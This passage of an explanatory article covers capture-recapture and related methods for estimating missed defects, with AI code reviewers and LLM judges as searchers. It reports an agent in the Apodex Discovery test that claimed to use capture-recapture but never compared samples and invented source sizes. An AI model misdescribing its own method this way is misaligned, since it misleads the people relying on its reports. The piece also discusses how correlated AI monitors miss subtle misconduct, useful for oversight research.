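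The jackknife asks how much the team would have lost with one auditor fewer. Twelve flaws have only one finder, so dropping an auditor loses 12/5 = 2.4 flaws on average. The method then assumes that the number of missed flaws is inversely proportional to the size of the team, so that it is c/5 for five auditors and c/4 for four. The difference between these is c/20. Setting that equal to 2.4 gives c = 48, so the five auditors missed 48/5 = 9.6 flaws and the total is 64.6. In general, with k searchers, D items found and f₁ items found by exactly one searcher,

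total ≈ D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

More elaborate versions also use the numbers of items found by two searchers, three searchers and so on.

With two searchers, this formula takes the number of items found and adds half the number that appear on only one list, so its estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number found. The estimate will therefore always be too low if the pair has found less than two-thirds of the items.

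Chao's estimator uses the items found exactly once and exactly twice. Suppose that each item has many small chances of being found, and that the average number of finds per item is λ. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of this kind, the chances that an item has zero, one or two finders are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and (λ²/2)e^(−λ). Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third leaves e^(−λ), which is the first. Replacing the probabilities with numbers of items gives

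missed ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of items found exactly twice. For the five auditors, this is 144/28, or about 5 missed flaws, and a total of about 60.

If items differ in difficulty, Chao's estimator is too low on average, so it is best understood as a lower bound. It is also sensitive to chance, because f₂ is in the denominator. If only 7 flaws, rather than 14, had exactly two finders, the estimate of missed flaws would double, and if none did, there would be no estimate.

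### The record in software inspection

Before AI agents, software engineers used these methods mainly in inspections, in which several of them separately read the same document to look for defects. If they estimated that many defects remained, they could inspect the document again before building anything on it.

Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to inspections in 1992. They used the model in which searchers differ in skill but all items are equally easy to find. Nobody knew how many defects their design documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors broadly agreed that they did. This is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, since inspectors don't know what they missed.

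A proper test needs documents with a known number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) ran an early test in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, using a text with 38 spelling and grammar errors in place of a software document. The standard estimate was too low. They then sorted the errors into easy and hard groups and estimated each group separately. Splitting the errors by whether more than 40% of the readers had found them improved the estimate, though it was still too low. Grouping the errors that only one reader had found made it too high, as expected, since the readers' lists don't overlap at all within that group.

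*An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) reports a later experiment on C programs in which the standard estimate was, by contrast, consistently too high. The inspectors had already found nearly all the defects, which left little room to underestimate how many remained. Estimates adjusted using experience from earlier inspections were significantly better.

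Briand and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison. They used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where six to eight people had read each of eight requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of two or more readers, applied six estimators to each team's lists of defects, and compared the results with the true totals. The table gives the median error for three of the estimators.

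| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone and everything alike | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

These are errors in the total number of defects, and the percentage errors in the number missed are larger. For example, if a document has 29 defects, an estimate that is 52% too low is about 14. Two inspectors who had found 12 defects would then conclude that 2 remained, when there were really 17. The jackknife probably did worst with two inspectors because of its ceiling.

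With four or more inspectors, the models that allow for differences between defects had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for teams of that size. Allowing for differences between inspectors did little to improve the estimates, perhaps because the NASA inspectors were all experienced. The result might be different for a team that mixes experts with beginners.

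Chao's estimators had less bias in small teams, but their estimates were occasionally far off. The worst estimate for any team of three was 15 times the true number of defects. For the model in which only defects differ, Chao's estimator also produced no estimate for 13% of the teams with fewer than four inspectors, compared with 0.5% for the jackknife.

An estimator that usually gives about half the true number could be corrected by doubling its estimates. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of correction by using the typical error on seven documents to adjust the estimates for the eighth. The overall median error moved close to zero, but the estimates for single documents didn't improve reliably. Estimates that had been far too low generally stayed too low, and those that had been about right became too high. Doubling every estimate also doubles the spread. With two inspectors, the correction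 increased the variance of the jackknife estimates by a factor of 3.7.

A simpler method is to ask the inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite research in which the median error of such guesses was zero. The statistical estimates for two or three inspectors did worse on this measure. However, a median error of zero means only that the guesses were too high about as often as they were too low, so an individual guess could still be far off.

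A decade after the method's introduction, most evaluations had recommended the jackknife, but there were few reports of teams using it in practice. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) had more data, from 73 inspectors, and found that the jackknife did worse than estimators based on sample coverage, which is the share of the total chance of detection that belongs to items already found. Most of the early studies gave only a single number for each inspection. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argued for intervals, which seems right given how widely the estimates vary.

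The most consistent finding is that the estimates are too low when some defects are harder to find than others and the team is small. Webster and Kemp argue that even then, a lower bound on the omissions is better than no estimate. If the estimate is 10 missed items and the likely bias is downward, there are probably at least 10, and another search is worthwhile. But a low estimate is a poor reason to stop, because a team would also get an estimate of one or two missed items if there were many that none of its members could recognise.

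### False alarms look like rare finds

The defects in the NASA inspections were known in advance, so the researchers could ignore false alarms. Most live searches produce some false alarms, and these particularly distort the estimates because they usually appear on only one list. The estimators treat items on only one list as evidence of how much remains, because real items that are hard to find usually appear on only one list too.

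In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) show how large the effect can be by simulating workers looking for duplicate records in a database. Of 1,000 pairs of records, 100 were duplicates. Each of 100 tasks contained 20 pairs chosen at random, and the workers recognised a duplicate 90% of the time. They marked duplicates 180 times in total, finding 83 different ones, 30 of which were marked only once.

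The estimator divides the number of items found by the sample coverage, which it takes to be one minus the share of marks that belong to items marked once (this is the Good-Turing estimate):

total ≈ 83 / (1 − 30/180) = 99.6

That is almost exactly right. Chung and colleagues then gave the workers a 1% chance of marking a pair that wasn't a duplicate. This added 19 false items, and the number of items marked only once rose from 30 to 46:

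total ≈ 102 / (1 − 46/208) = 131

A 1% error rate made the estimate 31% too high. The workers had missed 17 duplicates, but the estimate implies that 29 items were left to find.

One remedy is to ignore items marked only once and treat those marked twice as the rare ones. This removes most false alarms but discards the best evidence about what remains, and Chung and colleagues warn that the estimate may never converge on the true number. They prefer to collect several votes on each record and estimate how many of the current majority verdicts will eventually change. On three real datasets, this estimate stabilized quickly, while the older estimators were unstable. The method requires workers who are right more often than wrong, so it can't help with an error that most of them would misjudge.

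The simpler remedy is to check the reports before counting the overlap. If there are too many to check, the researcher can check a random sample of those that only one search produced, estimate what share is real, and scale down the count of such reports to match.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends on which rejections were correct, and nobody knows that for the check of PROBE's answer key. The researchers rejected 12 entries and an AI reviewer rejected 17, with 6 in common. If every rejection was correct, the estimate is 12 × 17 / 6 = 34 wrong entries, of which both missed 11. But if the 17 entries that only one of them rejected (6 by the researchers, 11 by the AI) were fine, both lists contain the same 6 wrong entries, and the estimate is 6, with none missed.

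### An agent that named the method and didn't use it

Running an AI agent four or five times may avoid the expense of having four or five engineers read a document, but runs of the same model are likely to miss many of the same items. Agents can also do the calculation themselves, though it is worth checking that they have.

*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a group of sources contains, as a company might before buying training data for a language model. The agent can take only small samples, and the sources partly duplicate one another. It is instructed to use capture-recapture.

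In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 drew about 30 documents from each source and had a language model judge their quality. It then scaled up the results by assuming that each source held about 100 documents. It submitted an estimate of 108, with a range of 75 to 145, but the true number was 1,505.

The agent had described its method as capture-recapture, but it never compared any samples, although it had downloaded the fingerprints it needed to do so (short codes computed from each document's content, which reveal repeats). It did take real samples, and its arithmetic was correct. The only number it invented was the size of the sources, which actually held 451, 463 and 1,498 documents.

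An AI reviewer, which read the record of the run without knowing the true answer, noticed the unused fingerprints. The researchers gave its criticism to the agent and ran the task again. This time the agent drew 450 times from the largest source and got 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 appeared twice. Chao's estimator gives

391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

which is the exact size of the source. Some of that precision was luck, as 45 repeats in place of 51 would have given about 1,650. But conditions were also unusually good. The method works well when every document has about the same chance of being drawn, and fingerprints make the matching nearly perfect. A search for bugs has neither advantage.

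The agent's final answer was still wrong. It submitted 2,471, with a range of 2,129 to 2,813. This was now 64% too high, and the true number was well below its range. The three sources and a package of 190 documents that the agent had bought contain only about 2,600 documents in total, whatever their quality. If its size estimates for the other two sources were also about right, the agent must have counted nearly every document as both unique and valuable. Capture-recapture had corrected its estimate of the largest source's size, but the total also depended on which documents were valuable and which were copies.

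Anyone given an estimate like this can ask how many items the searchers found once and how many twice. The second run produced those counts, but the first could not have.

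## What if the searchers miss the same things?

A large overlap between two searches is reassuring only if the searchers are independent. If both find the easy items and miss the hard ones, they will also overlap heavily, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate will make a poor search look nearly complete.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Half are easy, and an auditor has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other half are hard, and the chance is 10%. Two auditors with these same abilities search separately. On average, each finds 45 easy flaws and 5 hard ones, or 50 in total, and the number they share is

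(50 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 40.5 + 0.5 = 41

The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61. The auditors found 59 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that they missed 2 and that their combined recall is 97%. They actually missed 41, which makes their recall 59%.

These auditors never compared notes. Their lists are linked only because a flaw that A found is probably an easy one, which B probably found too. The size of the error depends on the correlation between the two searchers, written ρ, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always find and miss the same items. If each has a true recall of r, the share of A's finds that B also found is

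apparent recall = r + ρ × (1 − r)

Here r is 0.5 and ρ is 0.64, so the estimated recall is 0.82. Recall looks too high when the dependence is positive and too low when it is negative. If the second auditor were instead a specialist who finds 90% of the flaws that are hard for the first and 10% of the others, only 9 flaws would be found by both. The estimated number of missed flaws would then be 187, although the two auditors together had missed only 9.

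### The 23 flaws that eight agents missed

AI agents show strong positive dependence in SecPRBench, a code-review test that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It consists of 265 real code changes from nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Each change introduced a security flaw, except for seven that tried to repair one and failed. Yang and colleagues traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it. They usually checked this by running one attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to work after the change, but not before it or after the repair. Mechanical checks settled 217 cases, and people judged the other 48. Most other tests of this kind create a vulnerable change by undoing a later repair, which draws attention to the faulty lines.

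Eight agents reviewed each change once. They could read the rest of the project's code but not its history or the web.

| Agent | Flaws found | Recall | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 0.219 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 0.238 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 0.253 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 0.442 |
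| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 0.445 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 0.675 |
| All eight combined | 242 | 91.3% | 0.087 |

If the agents were independent, the chance that all eight would miss a given flaw would be the product of their separate shares:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.00019

Multiplying that by 265 flaws gives an expected 0.05 flaws missed by all eight agents, so if the agents were independent, they would probably have found every flaw between them. In fact, all eight missed the same 23. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 come from three different companies, and if their misses were independent, we would expect all three to miss the same three or four flaws. They all missed the same 27, and the other five agents found only four of those.

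SecPRBench has an answer key, so we can also check how wrong an overlap estimate would have been. The published counts are enough to do this for three pairs of searches. Two of the pairs use the same model with and without a security harness, a program that directs the model through a review. The harnesses are OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Defending Code.

| Two searches | Found by both | Found by one only | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
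|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol | 144 | 4 and 58 | 1.6 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 sol without and with Codex Security | 117 | 31 and 9 | 2.4 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without and with Defending Code | 181 | 11 and 31 | 1.9 | 37 |

The last row covers the 260 changes that the Defending Code run completed. A team that ran GPT-5.6 sol in both set-ups would estimate its combined recall at 98%, but the true figure was 59%.

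Yang and colleagues give four possible reasons for the 23 shared misses. The flaws may be hard to find, or the criteria for crediting a finding may be too strict. The AI model that judged the reports may have made the same mistake about several agents, or the agents may share gaps because they learned from similar data. The results can't separate these explanations. But the Defending Code run found six of the 22 it completed, so at least some of the 23 could be found. Three of those six were concurrency flaws, in which the result depends on the timing of operations. The run reported far more findings than the other agents did, with 14 to 32 in each of the six successful reviews.

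Most misses (the 68% mentioned earlier) were wrong diagnoses in the right file. The agents had opened a relevant file in nearly every case, which is unsurprising when the change itself points to it. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT agents described a logic error. Recall fell from 70% for flaws whose explanation involved one file to 39% for those involving five or more. A second reader with the same understanding of the code will probably make the same mistake. If someone matched the agents' lists by file, the wrong diagnoses would count as shared finds, which would raise the overlap and lower the estimate of missed flaws even further.

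### The missing cell

A better formula could not find the true total in the same data, because two lists show how many items both searchers found and how many each found alone, but not how many neither found. Each of the three programs below would produce, on average, the same pair of lists as the auditors in the first example.

| What the program contains | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
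| 61 flaws, each with an 82% chance of discovery | 41 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 flaws with a 90% chance and 50 with a 10% chance | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |
| The 61 flaws in the first row and 998 that neither auditor can recognise | 41 | 9 | 9 | 1,000 |

The lists fit all three equally well. Statisticians call the total "not identifiable", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not reveal it.

More searchers can help in some cases. Five auditors like those in the second row would find about 70 flaws, and Chao's estimator would give 33 as the number missed, close to the true 30. But if the chance of finding a hard flaw were 1% instead of 10%, five auditors would miss about 48, and the same estimator would give 6. No number of such auditors would reveal the 998 flaws in the third row. With eight searchers, items fall into 256 groups according to which searchers found them. We can see every group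 except the one that all eight missed, so estimating its size requires an assumption about how it relates to the other 255.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show how much can depend on that assumption. They used four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999, which together contain 4,400 people. Two lists came from separate interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch. The first had 1,528 people, the second had 685, and 108 were on both. If those two lists are independent, the total is

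1,528 × 685 / 108 ≈ 9,691

An earlier analysis instead assumed that the most complicated pattern of dependence, the one involving all four lists at once, was zero, which gives an estimate of 16,941. We can't tell from the counts alone which assumption is right. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the first because they can defend it from how the interviewers worked, whereas defending the second requires a judgement about ratios of odds ratios that few people could make. They recommend giving no estimate at all when no assumption is defensible. Webster and Kemp are less strict and consider a lower bound on omissions better than nothing, but a lower bound also depends on an assumption, that the dependence is positive.

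### Error rates inferred from agreement

Other methods try to estimate each searcher's error rate directly, without an answer key. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed one for cases where several people label the same items. It starts with the majority label for each item and calculates how often each person disagrees with it. It then gives more weight to people who seem more reliable, works out new labels, and repeats until the results barely change.

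Hui and Walter's 1980 method for medical tests applies two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields three independent counts, so there are six counts for estimating six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the rate of disease in each population.

Both methods use latent class models, which treat the truth as a hidden label that explains the visible results. These models assume that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why this assumption often fails in medicine. Tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or they may all be better at detecting severe disease.

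Suppose three monitors review 1,000 transcripts that contain 60 blatant incidents of misconduct and 40 subtle ones. All three flag the blatant incidents and nothing else. Since they agree about every transcript, the Dawid-Skene method would estimate that there were 60 incidents and that the monitors made no errors, although their true recall is 60%. The hidden label it finds is real, but it marks only blatant misconduct. Chang and Zhang point out that the monitors' outputs can never test the assumption that such a label is the truth.

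Adding terms for dependence may require more information than the data contain. Three tests on one population give seven independent counts, and the basic model already has seven unknowns. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains that with extra terms there may be no unique estimate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers also often don't know whether the tests depend on each other, or whether they do so only among the sick or only among the healthy. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a recent approach that uses prior assumptions to pull the dependence terms towards zero. These assumptions can produce an answer where the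 data alone would not, but only by adding outside information.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method on language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, a majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene ranged from slightly worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better. The models often agreed on wrong answers, which made those that shared the common mistakes look reliable.

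### What each kind of evidence can establish

Chang and Zhang describe what can still be learned when people check only the items that AI agents pass on. In their example, three AI reviewers nominated 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accepted 120 of those. There are four kinds of evidence about how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed.

| Evidence | What it establishes in the example |
|---|---|
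| Agreement among the reviewers | Only that they concur, since the experts might accept all 200 papers or none |
| Acceptance by the experts | Precision is 60%, and recall is between 13% and 100% |
| Overlap among the accepted papers | Recall is between 13% and 44%, if the reviewers are positively dependent |
| An audit of randomly chosen rejected papers | An estimate of the number missed, with no assumption about the reviewers |

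If reviewers all respond to the same features of a paper, and those features don't settle whether it is acceptable, adding more reviewers can't reduce the error below a certain level. The pattern of votes would also be the same whether the consensus was right or wrong.

To use the overlap, someone has to record which reviewer nominated each paper. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair nominated 6, and all three nominated 12. Consider only the papers that reviewer 3 passed over. Reviewer 1 found 36 acceptable ones, and reviewer 2 found 6 of those, or one in six. Positive dependence means that reviewer 2 did no better on the papers that reviewer 1 missed. Reviewer 2 found 30 of those, so there must have been at least 180 of them, and nobody found the remaining 150. Recall is therefore at most

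120 / (120 + 150) ≈ 44%

This is the same Lincoln-Petersen calculation, but it now gives a minimum of 150 missed papers instead of an estimate of about 150. The lower limit on recall stays at 13%, because there could be any number of acceptable papers that none of the reviewers can recognise.

The assumption holds if papers differ only in how easy they are to recognise, every reviewer does at least as well on the easier ones, and the reviewers are otherwise independent. It can fail when reviewers specialise, so Chang and Zhang suggest applying the bound separately within each specialism.

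The bound is informative here because the reviewers shared so few papers, and a small overlap can show that a search missed a lot. A large overlap can't show that a search missed little. The two auditors at the start shared 41 of their 50 flaws, so the bound shows only that they missed at least 2. For GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol, it gives at least 1.6, when the two had missed 59.

The counts also give an upper limit on what a fourth reviewer could add, provided that the reviewers are interchangeable. The third reviewer found 30 acceptable papers that the first two missed, so the fourth would also find 30 such papers on average. The third may already have found some of these, so the fourth would add at most 30 on average. With k agents, the limit for one more agent is the number of items that exactly one agent found, divided by k.

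The limit can be low even when many flaws remain. If a third auditor with the same abilities joined the two at the start, the team would find only 4 or 5 more flaws and still miss about 36. The limit doesn't apply to a new kind of agent, which might find many more.

Chang and Zhang compare the fourth reviewer with an audit. If the conference can get 200 more expert reviews, checking 192 of the rejected papers should turn up at least 36 acceptable ones, more than the fourth reviewer could add, and would also provide an estimate of how many remain. But the audit would use nearly all of those reviews, while a fourth reviewer might nominate only a few new papers for the experts to read.

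### Are different models different enough?

Using a different model for the second search may not solve the problem of similar searchers, because language models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

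In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicts fewer than one. Such panels are worth fewer votes than they appear to have. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about the average error:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

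Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were also worth about 2.6 votes.

Kohli tried simple ways of making the judges more varied. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the temperature (which makes answers more random) had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. So did keeping only the best model from each family, perhaps because the best models fail on the same hard questions. In *SynthAVE*, using models from different families did help, though the correlation between them was still high at 0.34, compared with 0.53 within a family.

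Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a wider group of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones.

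The table below uses the formula for apparent recall to show how much these correlations would matter in a search for 100 items where each searcher finds 50.

| Correlation | Pair of models with that correlation | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (independent searchers) | 25 | 25 |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one | 20 | 27 |
| 0.42 | Leading models from different companies | 6 | 36 |
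| 0.56 | Two of GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 39 |

Choosing between two answers is a different task from searching code, but the three SecPRBench pairs above had correlations of between 0.55 and 0.71. In PROBE too, repeated runs of one model tended to find the same bugs, and so did different models. Paina and colleagues found that other models had a 5% chance of finding a bug if none of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found it, and an 87% chance if all nine had.

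Given the figure of 0.07, a weak but different model might work as the second searcher, since the Lincoln-Petersen estimate needs that searcher to be independent, even if it isn't good. But the small models were right only 66% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so many of their errors may have been close to random and therefore uncorrelated with anything. In a search for bugs, a weak model might instead find only the easiest ones, and its overlap with a strong model would then be misleadingly high.

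A searcher that uses different information seems more promising. For example, one searcher might read code while the other runs the program, or one might read an agent's transcript while the other examines the server's own logs. In the Defending Code run, a new procedure found flaws that every agent had missed. However, it used the same model as one of the direct reviews, and the overlap between those two runs was still badly misleading. People may also be more independent searchers. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the language models, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and their majority also defined the correct answers. If the second searcher is very different, the dependence may become negative, as it probably did between PROBE's agents and maintainers. The estimated recall is then too low and can't serve as a safe upper limit.

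### Correcting for dependence

Another remedy is to keep the same searchers and change the calculation. For the auditors at the start, estimating the easy and hard flaws separately solves the problem. The easy group gives 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 and the hard group gives 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50, for a total of 100. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a general version, which requires two lists to be independent only among items with the same measured characteristics. For software, those could be the programming language, file size or type of flaw.

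The first difficulty is that the auditors share only 0.5 hard flaws on average, so about 60% of the time they would share none, and the formula would give no estimate for that group. The second is that the recorded characteristics have to capture what makes an item hard to find. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question. On the main dataset, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and this measure explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups.

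With three or more lists, researchers can add interaction terms, which allow two lists to overlap more or less than they would by chance. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of people in Brussels who inject drugs. A field study reached 169 people, two treatment centres had 167 and a crisis shelter had 90, which made 306 different people in all. The field study and the shelter had 56 people in common, so the estimate from those two lists is 169 × 90 / 56 = 272. That is fewer than the 306 people already seen, so the two lists must be positively dependent, meaning that they overlap more than they would by chance. The same check works for SecPRBench, where the estimate from GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol is 208 flaws, fewer than the 242 that the eight agents found together.

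With interaction terms for all three pairs of lists, the estimated number of people on none of them is the product of the counts for exactly one list and for all three, divided by the product of the counts for exactly two:

(89 × 103 × 21 × 27) / (24 × 29 × 13) ≈ 574

That makes a total of 880. Leaving out the term for the field study and the treatment centres gives 688 and fits the data about equally well. Other choices of terms give totals as low as 370. Standard methods for choosing among such models favour those that fit closely and have few terms, so they may drop a term needed to estimate the total correctly. Even the figure of 880 assumes that any two lists are related in the same way among people on the third list as among people not on it. Adding interaction terms replaces the assumption of independence with this one, which is harder to check.

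Sensitivity analysis doesn't choose a single assumption. It recalculates the total under a range of them. For two searchers, the formula is

missed ≈ odds ratio × (found only by A) × (found only by B) / (found by both)

The odds ratio is B's odds of finding an item that A found, divided by B's odds of finding one that A missed. It equals 1 if A and B are independent. In the Kosovo data, an odds ratio of 1.4 raises the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942, and a ratio of about 2 would raise it to the rival figure of 16,941. Sun and colleagues let the number of unseen people in Brussels differ from 574 by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction, which puts the total between about 520 and 1,870. Allowing for sampling error as well widens the range to 375–4,608.

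The result is reliable only if the range of odds ratios is realistic, and the ranges that seem reasonable for surveys of people would be far too narrow for AI agents. The odds ratios for the three SecPRBench pairs are 37, 45 and 20. In the earlier example, two auditors found 40 and 30 flaws with 20 in common, which gave an estimate of 10 missed. If they had been two runs of an AI agent with an odds ratio of 20, the estimate would have been about 200. A team could measure the odds ratio for its own agents on a benchmark with an answer key, but it would then have to assume that hard flaws are as common in its own code as in the benchmark, and as hard for both agents to find.

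## Can planted errors measure how much a searcher misses?

A team can hide known errors in its own material, have the searcher look for errors of every kind, and use the share of planted errors found to estimate the searcher's recall on the real ones. The team then does not have to assume that its material resembles a benchmark.

Software testers call this error seeding. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs to train and motivate programmers. He took the idea from radar stations, where simulated aircraft kept operators alert during long watches. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the computer scientist H. D. Mills with first suggesting planted errors as a way to estimate how many real errors a program contains.

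### The estimate and its margin of error

Write S for the number of planted errors, s for the number of those that the searcher finds, and n for the number of real errors that it finds. Then

recall ≈ s / S

total real errors ≈ n × S / s

Suppose an auditor finds 40 of the 50 errors planted in a program, along with 120 real ones. The estimated recall is 80%, so the program had about 150 real errors and about 30 remain.

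This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with planted errors in place of the first searcher's list, except that the person planting the errors can choose how hard they are to find. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the overlap between two auditors made a recall of 50% look like 82%. If someone plants ten errors as easy as the easy flaws and ten as hard as the hard ones, an auditor will find about nine of the easy errors and one of the hard ones, which gives the correct recall of 50%. Real errors can differ in difficulty without biasing the estimate, as long as the planted ones differ in the same way.

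The number of planted errors found also depends on luck. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. When a searcher finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the exact 95% interval for its recall is about 66% to 90%, which puts the number of real errors remaining anywhere from about 13 to 62. With 160 found out of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%, and the remainder is between about 21 and 42. (Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because the number of real errors found also varies by chance.)

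When only a few errors are planted, finding one more or one fewer of them can change the estimate a lot. The Air Force report gives the example of a programmer who finds 25 errors in a program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 80 real errors, which is correct. If 6 are planted, the estimate falls to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105.

### How many planted errors a strong claim needs

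A searcher with a recall of 99% has a 0.99^S chance of finding all S planted errors. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, this chance has to be 5% or less:

S ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the test needs 299 planted errors, and the searcher must find every one.

| Recall to be shown with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
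| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the test allows one miss, showing 99% recall takes 473 planted errors. A searcher with a true recall of 99.5% should pass the test that allows no misses, but it would find all 299 planted errors only 22% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. Suppose someone makes 300 planted errors from 30 templates, ten from each. If the searcher tends to find or miss errors from the same template together, with a correlation of 0.5, the 300 provide only about as much information as 55 independent errors.

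### Are planted errors as hard to find as real ones?

All of these figures depend on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If the auditor who found 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones had found only half of the real errors, another 120 would remain, four times the estimate. Planting 5,000 errors instead of 50 would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting it.

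*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job. The researchers made 408 copies, each with one planted error, and measured how hard errors were to find by how long a program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and original errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, and the researchers took this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally difficult. But errors of the same type differed in difficulty, so matching planted errors to real ones by type may not be enough. Occasionally a planted error even corrected an original one, which changed the number the method was supposed to estimate.

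Much more evidence comes from mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. Testers create mutants automatically, run the project's tests on them, and count how many make a test fail. The share that do is the tests' recall on planted errors.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether mutants resemble real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the project's tests with and without one that exposes the fault. If adding that test also caught more mutants, they considered the fault coupled to those mutants. They found such coupling for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of artificial change,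 and the researchers attributed the remaining 17% to an inherent limit of the method. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code they ran. However, larger sets of tests tend to catch more of both.

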